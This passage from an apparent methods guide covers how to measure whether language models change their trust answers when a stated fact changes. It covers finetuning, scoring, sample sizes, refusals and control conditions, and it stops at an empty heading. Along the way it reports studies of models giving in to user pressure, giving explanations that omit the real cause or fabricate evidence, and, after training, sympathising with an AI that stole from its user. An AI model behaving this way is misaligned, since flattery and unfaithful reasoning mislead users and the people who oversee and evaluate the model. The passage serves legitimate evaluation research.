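A model may accept and use a fact without changing its evaluative answers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not on tangential questions or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that stated political opinions carried over to a practical task more readily. Stated opinions still wouldn't be a better manipulation for a trust test, because they would teach the model an answer instead of giving it a reason for one.

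Editing an opinion directly in a language model can change the opinion but not the facts that supported it. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse two small models' answers about the positions of American public figures. These "factual opinions" are facts about other people's views, not the model's own attitudes. After one edit, Mistral-7B's answer stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then described her work on a ban on assault weapons.

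Cao and colleagues scored responses 0 if the edit had failed, 1 if the model stated the new position with no evidence or with contradictory evidence, and 2 if the evidence supported it. Average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3 for mechanistic editing and most forms of finetuning. After mechanistic editing, Llama-3.1-8B chose the new position on 95% of multiple-choice questions when it answered immediately, but succeeded on only 33% when it had to analyse the evidence first. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, because the analysis also had to support the new position. Still, an immediate answer to Q57 could also change while the model's reasons stay the same.

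Asking the model to give evidence after its answer raised the average score to about 1.9, but the model fabricated much of that evidence. The reasons a model gives after answering are therefore weak proof that it believes them. Reasoning before the answer is more informative, which also supports using it in the main test.

A 2026 experiment on AI moral personhood came closer to testing an attitude. A researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about a fictional consortium that concluded in 2027 that some advanced AI agents are moral persons. The trained model scored highly on the belief-depth tests, and the original model also did well when its prompt contained the consortium's findings. The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen bitcoin from its user and claimed to deserve it for degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers more sympathetic to the AI than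 to the human rose from almost zero to 38% after training, and rose further when the findings were in the prompt.

Prompting may have worked better because every prompt included the findings. The trained model usually mentioned the consortium only in response to a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", and most of the questions contained none. If that explanation is right, the 38% understates how much the belief could affect the model's answers. In longer simulated conversations, the trained model's behaviour changed considerably in a scenario about AI welfare but little in five others.

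The experiment doesn't show how far the facts alone changed the model's sympathies, because the description of the findings also included the statement that the interests of these AI agents "generate genuine claims on those who deploy them", which is close to the sympathetic answer itself. The researcher wrote an opposite version, in which the consortium rejected moral personhood, but used it only to score the belief tests. Training a second copy of the model on that version would have separated the effect of the consortium's conclusion from the effect of simply reading about AI personhood.

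The researcher should run the manipulation check in separate conversations, so that its questions about wallets don't come just before Q57 and affect the answer. The check uses the same passages or trained copies as the main test. It asks what the return rate was, whether the report is credible, and how many of ten lost wallets strangers would return. The check passes if the model nearly always gives the correct rate and rates the report as credible, and if its estimate for the ten wallets moves in the right direction by more than that question's noise floor. With SDF, the model should also mention the fact without being asked about it directly. The researcher should interpret an unchanged answer to Q57 as evidence about the model's attitude only if the check has passed.

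## Why scores give models too little credit for responding

A model can accept a changed fact, change its answers to Q57 because of it, and still get a sensitivity score of zero. Under-crediting means scoring a model as less responsive than it is because the measure misses part of its response. It usually comes from ordinary choices about how to count answers, which replies to drop and which items to ask, and most of these choices leave a sign in the data.

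### Counting flips of the majority answer

Suppose a model answers Q57 fifty times after reading that strangers returned 25 of 100 wallets, and fifty times after reading that they returned 75. It chooses "most people can be trusted" 28 times in the first case and 43 times in the second. That is the majority answer in both cases, so the model scores zero on a measure that counts only changes in the majority answer.

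The shares of trusting answers, however, are 0.56 and 0.86, a difference of 0.30. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44/50 + 0.86 × 0.14/50) ≈ 0.086, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.47. In log-odds, the shift is ln(43/7) − ln(28/22) ≈ 1.57, so the odds of a trusting answer are almost five times as high. Reporting the shares fixes the problem when the flip score is zero despite a difference like this.

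Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, criticise flip scores for the same reason and replace them with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change. With two answers, this is the size of the difference in shares, 0.30 in the example.

*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, suggests how much counting flips can miss. Even when a model's decision stayed the same, the probabilities behind it moved by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points in specialised decision models and 6 to 16 in the underlying general models, depending on what the researchers had changed. Misleading cues raised the probability of the wrong answer, and helpful cues raised that of the right one. But irrelevant information and changes in presentation also moved the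 probabilities, so measuring probabilities picks up more noise as well as more of the response.

Scoring by flips does less harm in a test with many questions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, compared a flip-based score with a probability-based one across 75 models, and the flip-based score explained 92% of the variance in the other. Over thousands of examples, some answers start close enough to 50% to flip, but a test built on Q57 alone can't count on having such answers.

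A flip score can also miss shifts in one direction. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) had four models state how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients, Person A and Person B, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. Their flip rate counts only runs in which Person B's probability rises above 0.5, so even a large shift towards Person A scores zero. They made the average shift their main outcome, partly because precise flip rates would have required an impractical number of runs.

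### How many samples a smaller shift needs

The number of samples needed for each version of the fact is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the expected shares of trusting answers. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same two targets in its worked example, which looks for a difference of 3 percentage points between models.

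| Shift from a share of 0.56 | Samples per version |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 85 |
| 0.10 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 1,520 |
| 0.03 | 4,250 |

With 50 samples per version, the test reliably detects only shifts of about 0.25 or more, and detecting a shift half that size takes roughly four times as many samples. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't respond. If the counts had been 28 and 30, the difference would be 0.04 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.23, which doesn't rule out a fairly large response. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating such a bound whenever a test finds no change.

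The samples should still cover several wordings. Very large samples also risk giving models too much credit, because even a trivial difference between two passages will eventually become statistically significant, so the shift still has to exceed the noise floor.

### Coarse scales

A two-option question detects a change in trust only if the model switches options. If a model gives the same answer to Q57 in every sample of both versions, but its forecast for ten lost wallets changes by four, the question's scale may be too coarse to show a change in its trust. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) addresses this by asking models to choose between two opposing statements and also to give a rating from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

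Ratings need far fewer samples than two-option answers if the model gives similar ratings each time. In a pilot by Gibson and colleagues, the stated probabilities varied little between runs, so 20 runs would be enough to estimate the average shift to within 0.010 to 0.014 for the background details with the largest effects. With 20 two-option answers, a share near 0.5 can be estimated only to within about 0.22.

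This precision can mislead, however. A rating that moves from 60 to 61 in every run shows a reliable shift, but one too small to matter in practice, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large a shift counts. Models also concentrate their answers on a few points of a scale, as they did on the European survey questions, so a model can keep answering 70 after the facts change, just as it can keep choosing the same option.

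### Answers that start near the end of the scale

A lopsided baseline leaves little room for movement in one direction. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are trusting without any fact, 96% after an encouraging fact and 60% after a discouraging one. Three reasonable measures describe these shifts quite differently:

| Fact | Share of trusting answers | Difference | Fraction of available room | Change in log-odds |
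|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.90 to 0.96 | +0.06 | 0.60 | +0.98 |
| Discouraging | 0.90 to 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.33 | −1.79 |

The discouraging fact had five times the effect of the encouraging one by the plain difference, nearly twice the effect in log-odds, and a smaller effect as a fraction of the available room. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) adjusts for room when comparing how far models raise a patient's estimated risk after bad news with how far they lower it after good news. Since the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, the researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results and report the plain shares as well.

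Of the repairs, log-odds is the most likely to give too much credit. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that it magnifies small movements near 0 and 1. With 50 samples, going from 49 trusting answers to 50 makes the log-odds infinite. The usual fix, adding half an answer to each count, still gives a shift of 1.12, so one changed answer produces a shift over two-thirds as large as the one in the main example. If all 50 answers are trusting in both versions, only a finer scale or a fact that should reduce trust can reveal a response.

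### Refusals and "it depends"

Suppose the question also allows "it depends". After the discouraging passage, 15 of 50 answers are trusting, 5 are careful and 30 are "it depends". After the encouraging passage, 30 are trusting, 10 are careful and 10 are "it depends". If the researcher excludes the "it depends" answers as missing data, the trusting share is 0.75 both times and the measured shift is zero, even though the model gave the trusting answer twice as often after the encouraging passage.

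A non-response rate that differs between versions is the sign to look for. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, which gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion. In the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, three models' response rates were significantly related to the information in the prompt. Some of the missing answers may have been unfinished replies rather than refusals, because the reasoning models had only 2,000 tokens in which to reason and answer, so it is worth reading a sample before interpreting them.

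A model can respond to a changed fact by switching to or from a neutral answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was generally incompetent. The models almost always answered "undetermined". When the researchers removed the information about wealth, two of the three often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. Discarding the neutral answers would have hidden this effect.

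Such answers can also be too common to discard. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Excluding these answers changed how well the models' abstract values matched their choices in dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

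In the example, the total variation distance across all three answers is ½(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.40) = 0.40. Counting "it depends" as half a trusting answer gives scores of 0.60 and 0.70, which differ by only 0.10 but, unlike the distance, show which way the answers moved. Because the distance can't be negative, chance inflates it on average. Even with two options and no real change, two sets of 50 answers with shares near 0.5 would differ by about 0.08 on average.

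Refusals have no natural place on the scale. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes them and checks its results by filling each gap with the most common answer to that item. In a fact test, filling gaps this way would pull both versions towards the same answer. A safer check is to count every refusal as trusting in one version and careful in the other, then the reverse. With five refusals among 50 replies in each version, the difference between the two versions' shares of trusting answers could be 0.10 higher or lower than if no refusals counted as trusting.

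Abstentions should also be reported separately because they can be mistaken for stability. *DeltaLogic* (2026) edits the premises of logic problems and checks whether models revise their conclusions. Qwen3-0.6B never wrongly changed a correct answer, but it answered "uncertain" to all 30 edited problems.

### Facts that give no reason for a new answer

Sometimes a score accurately shows that a model's answers didn't change, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model is unresponsive. For example, a failed manipulation check can show that the model didn't believe the changed fact.

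A model's answer may also stay the same because the model had already assumed the fact it was given. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 0.75, worth 20 observations. After reading that people returned 75 of 100 wallets, it should estimate (15 + 75)/120 = 0.75, unchanged. After reading that they returned 25 of 100, it should lower its estimate to 40/120 = 0.33. Asking for the forecast without any passage reveals such an assumption, and comparing the forecasts from the two versions of the passage avoids the problem.

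The fact may also concern a different group from the one the item names. Kumar and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI users as either mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. The copies then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner with a record of ten generous exchanges. When the partner was described simply as a person, the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent about $7.30, a gap of $1.30. When the partner was described as a user of an AI assistant, they sent about $8.60 and $3.70, a gap of $4.90. A test that asked only about people in general would therefore have measured about a quarter of the effect.

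A report about foreign visitors returning wallets bears more directly on Q63 (trust in people of another nationality) than on Q57 (trust in most people). The fix is to add a question about the group the fact describes, but not one that merely restates the fact, such as "Can people who find wallets be trusted?" after a passage about wallets.

### Shifts that disappear in an average

If a fact raises the trusting share by 0.20 in four wordings and lowers it by 0.20 in four others, the average shift is zero. With 50 answers per wording and version, and shares near 0.5, chance alone would give the eight differences a standard deviation of about 0.10. Here it is 0.21, and the excess indicates opposite shifts. The next step is to find out how the two groups of wordings differ. Perhaps half are about what people are like and half are about how to behave.

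Shifts can also point in opposite directions between models and set-ups. Gibson and colleagues sometimes added the new sentence in the same conversation, where the model could see its first answer, and sometimes in a new one. The shift differed significantly between the two set-ups in 16 of 32 comparisons. In 11 of these, it was more favourable to Person B in the same conversation, and in the other five it was more favourable in a new one.

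An average can also dilute a response that appears in only some items. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, finetuning shifted two of seven dimensions of a model's behaviour most clearly, while the overall score didn't move. Reporting each dimension separately reveals such shifts, but with enough dimensions, one or two will shift by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two dimensions and used only those in the main study.

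That study also found that reasoning can hide a shift in behaviour. Kaplan finetuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved as it did after training on correct advice until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Training a model on a fact about wallets might also affect only its direct answers, which is another reason to run the smaller test without reasoning. But a shift in direct answers doesn't show that the model would give the new answer after reasoning.

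### Judges that require the fact in the reply

Some scoring rules use a judge, often another language model, that counts a model as responding to a changed fact only if its reply cites that fact. This misses cases where the model uses the fact without mentioning it. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, added hints to factual multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user liked one option. When the hint switched the answer to the hinted option, Qwen3.5-9B named the hint as a reason in 22.5% of cases and Gemma-4-12B in 12%, after adjusting for switches due to chance. A judge that required a citation would have missed more than three-quarters of these switches.

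The figures are probably a poor guide to the wallet questions, because a model may have learned not to cite a user's liking for an option, which is a bad reason for choosing it, while a wallet return rate is a respectable reason. Still, if the shares choosing each option differ between versions and the judge gives almost no credit for responding, the judge's scoring is probably the problem. Scoring the chosen option separately from the explanation fixes this, but it also counts shifts that something other than the fact may have caused.

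### The model's own account as a measure

A model's own account of how much a fact affects its answer is best treated as one more measurement, to compare with how its answer responds when the fact changes. Asking for that account would be easier than changing the fact and testing the model again.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) made this comparison in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* with ten vision-language models, which take images and text. A model saw one of two inputs, such as the plot summary of a film without its poster. It answered, predicted the answer it would give with both inputs, and judged whether the first input was enough. The researchers then supplied both. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

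| Task | Predicted change (median) | Actual change (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres from plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0% | 7.4% |

Part of this gap comes from the study's prompt, which included a remark that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing it for two models raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, although actual change remained higher in most comparisons.

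A model that hasn't seen a poster also can't know which genres the poster will suggest. It may think a change is quite likely and still predict its current answer, because that answer is more likely than any single alternative. Judging whether the input was enough avoids this problem, but models did poorly there too. On the film task, models were usually right when they said the input was insufficient, but they said so in a median of only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed.

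The counterfactual-edit method by Matton and colleagues tests explanations after the fact. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and calculate two numbers for each concept:

- **Causal effect:** how far the distribution of answers moves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares before and after the edit. Going from 0.56 to 0.86 in the wallet example gives 0.21.
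- **Explanation-implied effect:** the share of explanations that credit the concept with influencing the answer.

The correlation between the two across concepts measures how faithful the explanations are. Because 50 answers give noisy estimates, the method pools information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. On 30 medical questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all with wide intervals. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it. It almost always cited vital signs, which had little effect.

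Newer models' explanations carry some information about how the models will answer related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models predicted each one's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

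Of all the questions in these studies, their moral dilemmas are the closest to attitude questions. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

A model can also write the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for a small change to the input that would alter their answer, then checks whether it does. An edit succeeds only if the label changes, so this check is also a flip score. For Q57, an edit that lowered the trusting share from 0.86 to 0.56 would count as a failure because the label would stay the same.

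The general lesson applies to attitude questions better than the numbers do. A trust test changes one stated fact rather than a whole image, and the model can read that fact before predicting its effect. A tester can therefore describe both wallet results to the model and ask how many of 50 answers to Q57 would be trusting after each. If the model predicts 30 and 32 but the actual counts are 28 and 43, it has predicted a shift of 0.04 in the share of trusting answers, when the measured shift is 0.30.

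Counting how often explanations mention the wallets is less informative, since a wordy model may repeat everything in the passage. Siegel and colleagues point out that copying the entire input would pass a test that only checks for omissions. If the model cites colour in the passages about brown and black wallets as often as it cites the return rate in the main passages, its mentions are weak evidence of what changed its answer.

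## Shifts that the changed fact did not cause

A sensitivity score can also be too high because of over-crediting, which means counting a shift as a response to the fact when something else caused it. Suppose a model gives more trusting answers after reading that strangers returned 75 of 100 wallets than after reading that they returned 25. It may have revised its estimate of how honest strangers are, but it may also have treated the passage as a hint about the answer the user wants, or responded to the mood of the news. Keeping the rest of the wording identical doesn't rule out either alternative, because changing the number also changes which answer the user seems to want and how cheerful the story is.

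### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's apparent views. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) measured how far endorsement alone changes answers. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two-option questions on facts and morals, then added that experts or most people favoured one option, without giving any reason. They collected 972,000 responses.

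With strongly worded endorsements, the models abandoned 31.8% of their correct factual answers when the endorsement was wrong and corrected 40.2% of their wrong ones when it was right. On moral questions, the figures were 37.1% and 36.8%. A one-sentence opinion without evidence therefore changed about a third or more of the answers. When the models reasoned briefly before answering, the 37.1% rose to 50.7%, so such reasoning does not protect a trust test from this problem.

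Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow pressure towards right and wrong answers about equally on moral questions. The ratio of the two rates averaged 1.04 across models, compared with 1.58 on factual questions. The moral result is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If the labels are unrelated to a model's own judgments, pressure towards the "right" answer should work as well as pressure towards the "wrong" one.

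*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied who endorsed it. The models followed experts and textbooks far more often than the user, and the user more often than an unnamed friend or other person. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Much apparent sycophancy may therefore come from giving too much weight to any claim in the prompt, so presenting the wallet passage as a document instead of a user's message won't necessarily remove it.

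Both studies tested endorsements without supporting arguments, though often of answers to factual questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested opinions backed by arguments. They recorded eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a position one to six points from the model's answer. Seven of the eight models became less likely to adopt the exact position as the distance grew. On average, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the position was at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away.

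A distant view can still move the average answer about as much as a close one. Closing 40% of a two-point gap moves it by 0.8 points, and closing 15% of a five-point gap moves it by 0.75. The pattern did not appear on 17 factual questions, so it may not apply to a forecast about wallets, but it could well affect Q57. If a model gives trusting answers 90% of the time, "most people can be trusted" is close to its own view and "need to be very careful" is far from it. A control that uses opinions should therefore include both of these.

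Wang and Koch also attributed the same position to different sources. GPT-4o came to favour it in 91% of cases when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when presented as the user's and 17% when presented as another AI's. The differences were smaller in newer models. Starting a new conversation for each version of the fact prevents the model's earlier answer from influencing its next one.

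### Tone and phrasing

How a prompt states a claim affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 forms. They analysed 16 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only the facts that each one knew. A model counted as accepting a claim only if it confirmed the false answer and rejected the true one, which guards against a general preference for "yes" or "no".

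Across models, emotional appeals, formal language, appeals to authority, commands such as "Remember that...", and language addressed to a child were more persuasive than average. Hedged statements, questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. The study tested facts, not attitudes, but its results are a good reason to keep the form of the passage fixed. If strangers "returned 75 wallets" in one version and "heartlessly kept 75 wallets" in the other, the second version adds an emotional appeal as well as changing the number returned.

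Phrasing also affects whether models acknowledge what a user believes. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), the accuracy gap between true and false beliefs ranged from +50% with "I vaguely remember" to −14% with "I seriously doubt". An opinion control should therefore express the same degree of certainty in both versions.

Small irrelevant details may matter less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Minor edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models were asked again without edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

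Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator, so an opinion that adds no facts can shift answers against that opinion. Some of the other additions supplied relevant facts, such as that the narrator had behaved this way before, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these mixed new evidence with rhetoric.

However, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) found that unrelated paragraphs and conversation topics significantly changed models' scores on values questionnaires. Those models were much older, and a paragraph is a larger change than a sentence. Given both results, researchers need to measure whether an irrelevant passage affects answers to Q57.

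### Length and accumulated context

Context drift is a change in a model's answers as text builds up in its prompt. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, six models answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control before and after reading political publications of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. Longer reading generally produced more changes when the texts were conservative, while most changes came early when they were progressive. The study tested political opinions after long arguments, not responses to a single fact.

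To test whether relevant information caused the shifts, the researchers identified the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic and masked 10, 50, 100 or 200 of them with a redaction mark. They used three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten topics. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases before masking and in 83% to 90% after it. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 16.7% of cases before masking and in 6.7% to 16.6% after it. But each rate covers only about 30 cases, so a drop from 16.7% to 6.7% means two changes instead of five.

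The study attributes the shifts mainly to the broader framing of the texts, but another part of the experiment suggests a different explanation. Grok 4 changed its position in 76.7% of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, and in 90% when it read fifty. The relevant sentences alone were nearly enough to produce the shifts, and so was the rest of the text without them. The texts may give so many reasons for their position that plenty remain after some are deleted. Also, the sentences that closely match a topic are not always the ones that give reasons for a position.

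Masking is therefore a poor way to test for the effect of length. A better control is a text of the same length on an unrelated subject. Comparing a long article with no article requires this control, but comparing the two wallet passages does not.

### Shared words and guessing the purpose

A model may favour an answer because the answer shares words with the passage. The risk is greater with longer texts, since an encouraging article is likely to use "trusted" more often and a discouraging one "careful". To test for this, a researcher can add those words without adding evidence, such as by saying that the wallets came from a supplier called Trusted Goods in one version and Careful Goods in the other. If changing the name shifts the answer, the researcher should remove the shared words from the passages or reword the answer options.

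A model may also infer that the passage is meant to affect its answer. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what an experimenter expects. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found in an experiment with over 12,000 people that telling participants the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. Language models may react differently because they are trained to follow instructions.

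Researchers can test whether a model's answers shift because it guesses the purpose of the test by keeping the passage the same and adding either "We expect this report to make readers more trusting" or "We expect this report to make readers less trusting". If the answers follow the stated expectation, part of the shift measured after changing the fact may also come from guessing the purpose. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the test is about is less informative, because a model can guess correctly without using the guess in its answer.

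### Four conditions

A practical design compares a relevant fact with three controls: an irrelevant fact that is equally vivid, a bare opinion, and the relevant fact from an unreliable source. Each needs an encouraging and a discouraging version. The brown and black wallets from the selectivity test are too dull for this purpose, since nobody is pleased or upset by the colour of a wallet. A better irrelevant passage would be:

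> In May 2026, researchers from a public university put a numbered ring and a small radio transmitter on each of 100 seabirds that had broken a wing in a storm. Within 30 days, 75 were flying again and the other 25 had died.

The control story has the same source, date and numbers as the wallet passage, and it is similarly good or bad news, but it is unrelated to whether people are honest. Its discouraging version swaps 75 and 25. Before using the story, the researcher should ask a few readers to rate both pairs of passages for vividness and mood.

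The table gives invented results for Q57, with 400 answers to each version.

| Condition | Encouraging version | Trusting share, discouraging version | Trusting share, encouraging version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | Strangers returned 75 of 100 wallets | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Irrelevant fact | 75 of 100 injured seabirds recovered | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Bare opinion | "I think most people can be trusted" | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
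| Unreliable source | A website known for inventing studies reports that strangers returned 75 of 100 wallets | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The discouraging opinion is "I think you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Both opinions repeat an answer option, so a shift in this condition could come from agreement with the user, word overlap, or both. The supplier names can help separate these two causes.

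### Subtracting the irrelevant shift

The calculation is a difference of differences:

relevance effect = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*I*₁ − *I*₀),

where *R* and *I* are the trusting shares for the relevant and irrelevant facts, and 1 and 0 mark the encouraging and discouraging versions. Here it gives (0.86 − 0.56) − (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Only 0.12 of the original shift is attributable to the fact's relevance, and a researcher who reported 0.30 would have overstated the response by a factor of 2.5.

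The result is also less certain than a single shift because it combines the sampling error of four shares. With 400 answers per version, the standard error is about 0.044 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.21. With 50 answers per version, the interval would be roughly −0.12 to 0.36. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 requires about 415 answers per version, compared with 32 for the original shift of 0.30. These figures account only for sampling error, so the effect must also exceed the noise floor.

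*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used a similar subtraction to measure sycophancy. Models estimated the probability of an outcome from evidence alone, then with a third party's opinion added, and then with the user's opinion instead. The study measured shifts in log-odds on questions about moral judgments, cultural norms and how conversations would end.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion produced a total shift of 0.152, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.54. A third party's opinion produced a shift of 0.083, leaving 0.069 due to the user being the source. For GPT-4o-mini, the total shift was 0.398 and the third-party shift was 0.323, leaving 0.075. The two models are therefore almost equally sycophantic by this measure, although GPT-4o-mini's total shift was more than twice as large.

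### When the subtraction removes too much

Subtracting 0.18 assumes that mood and other irrelevant influences add the same amount to the answer in both pairs of passages. This can fail when the trusting share is near 0 or 1. Suppose mood or relevance alone would raise the share from 0.70 to 0.90, and both together would raise it to 0.97. The irrelevant passage produces a shift of 0.20 and the relevant one a shift of 0.27. The subtraction leaves 0.07 for relevance, although relevance alone would have produced 0.20. Calculating the shifts in log-odds avoids the problem if the two influences add up on that scale, which they may not.

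Mood may also have a stronger effect when a passage contains no other useful information. A model might respond to the seabirds' fate but ignore the mood of the wallet story because that story gives it a return rate to work with. The entire 0.30 would then be a response to the fact. If the seabird story is less vivid than the wallet story, however, the subtraction removes too little. It is best to report both the 0.30 and the 0.12, along with the readers' ratings.

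The irrelevant fact might not be fully irrelevant either. If volunteers had nursed the seabirds back to health, the story would be evidence of human kindness, and subtracting its effect would remove part of a reasonable response. Even without volunteers, a model may fill in details the passage leaves out. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a related problem that Gui and Toubia (2023) identified in simulated economic experiments. Changing the treatment can also change the context the model generates around it. For example, a high return rate might lead a model to answer as if the city were wealthier.

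The 0.22 shift for the bare opinion should not be subtracted. The wallet passage contains no opinion from the user, and an explicit opinion is probably a much stronger hint than the passage. Atwell and colleagues point out that an opinion can also be evidence, because the user may know something about the people around her. The shift is more useful as a warning that the model is easily swayed.

A fact from an unreliable source usually provides some evidence too. If there is an 80% chance that the website invented the wallet study, the forecast in the Bayesian example should still differ by about 0.09 between the two versions, a fifth of the difference for a fully reliable report. In the table, subtracting the irrelevant shift leaves 0.06 for the unreliable source and 0.12 for the reliable one. The unreliable report shifts the model's answers about half as much as the reliable one, which seems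 too much, although the difference between 0.06 and 0.12 is well within sampling error.

Low shifts in the control conditions don't by themselves show good judgment. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but half of the suggestions were correct, so it also missed many useful corrections. The gap between the source and user rates is 6 percentage points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5, which makes Sonnet 5 look more discerning, but the ratio of the two rates is about 1.3 for both models.

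## Whether the result holds on a different instrument

If a shift on Q57 remains after all of these controls, the model has responded to the wallet figure, but only on one question. Its advice to a user and the amount of money it would risk on a stranger might stay the same. Behaviour is instrument-specific when it appears on one instrument but is absent or reversed on another meant to measure the same attitude.

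The closest evidence on how much a changed fact affects a model's trust comes from instruments other than the WVS trust questions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes Q62 and Q63 among its 31 WVS questions, but it tests whether models with personas reproduce the differences between groups of people. Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a changed fact. They changed what models had read about the users of AI assistants, then measured trust with questionnaires, money games and ordinary requests. The results from these instruments agreed in some comparisons and conflicted in others.

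### Why instruments disagree

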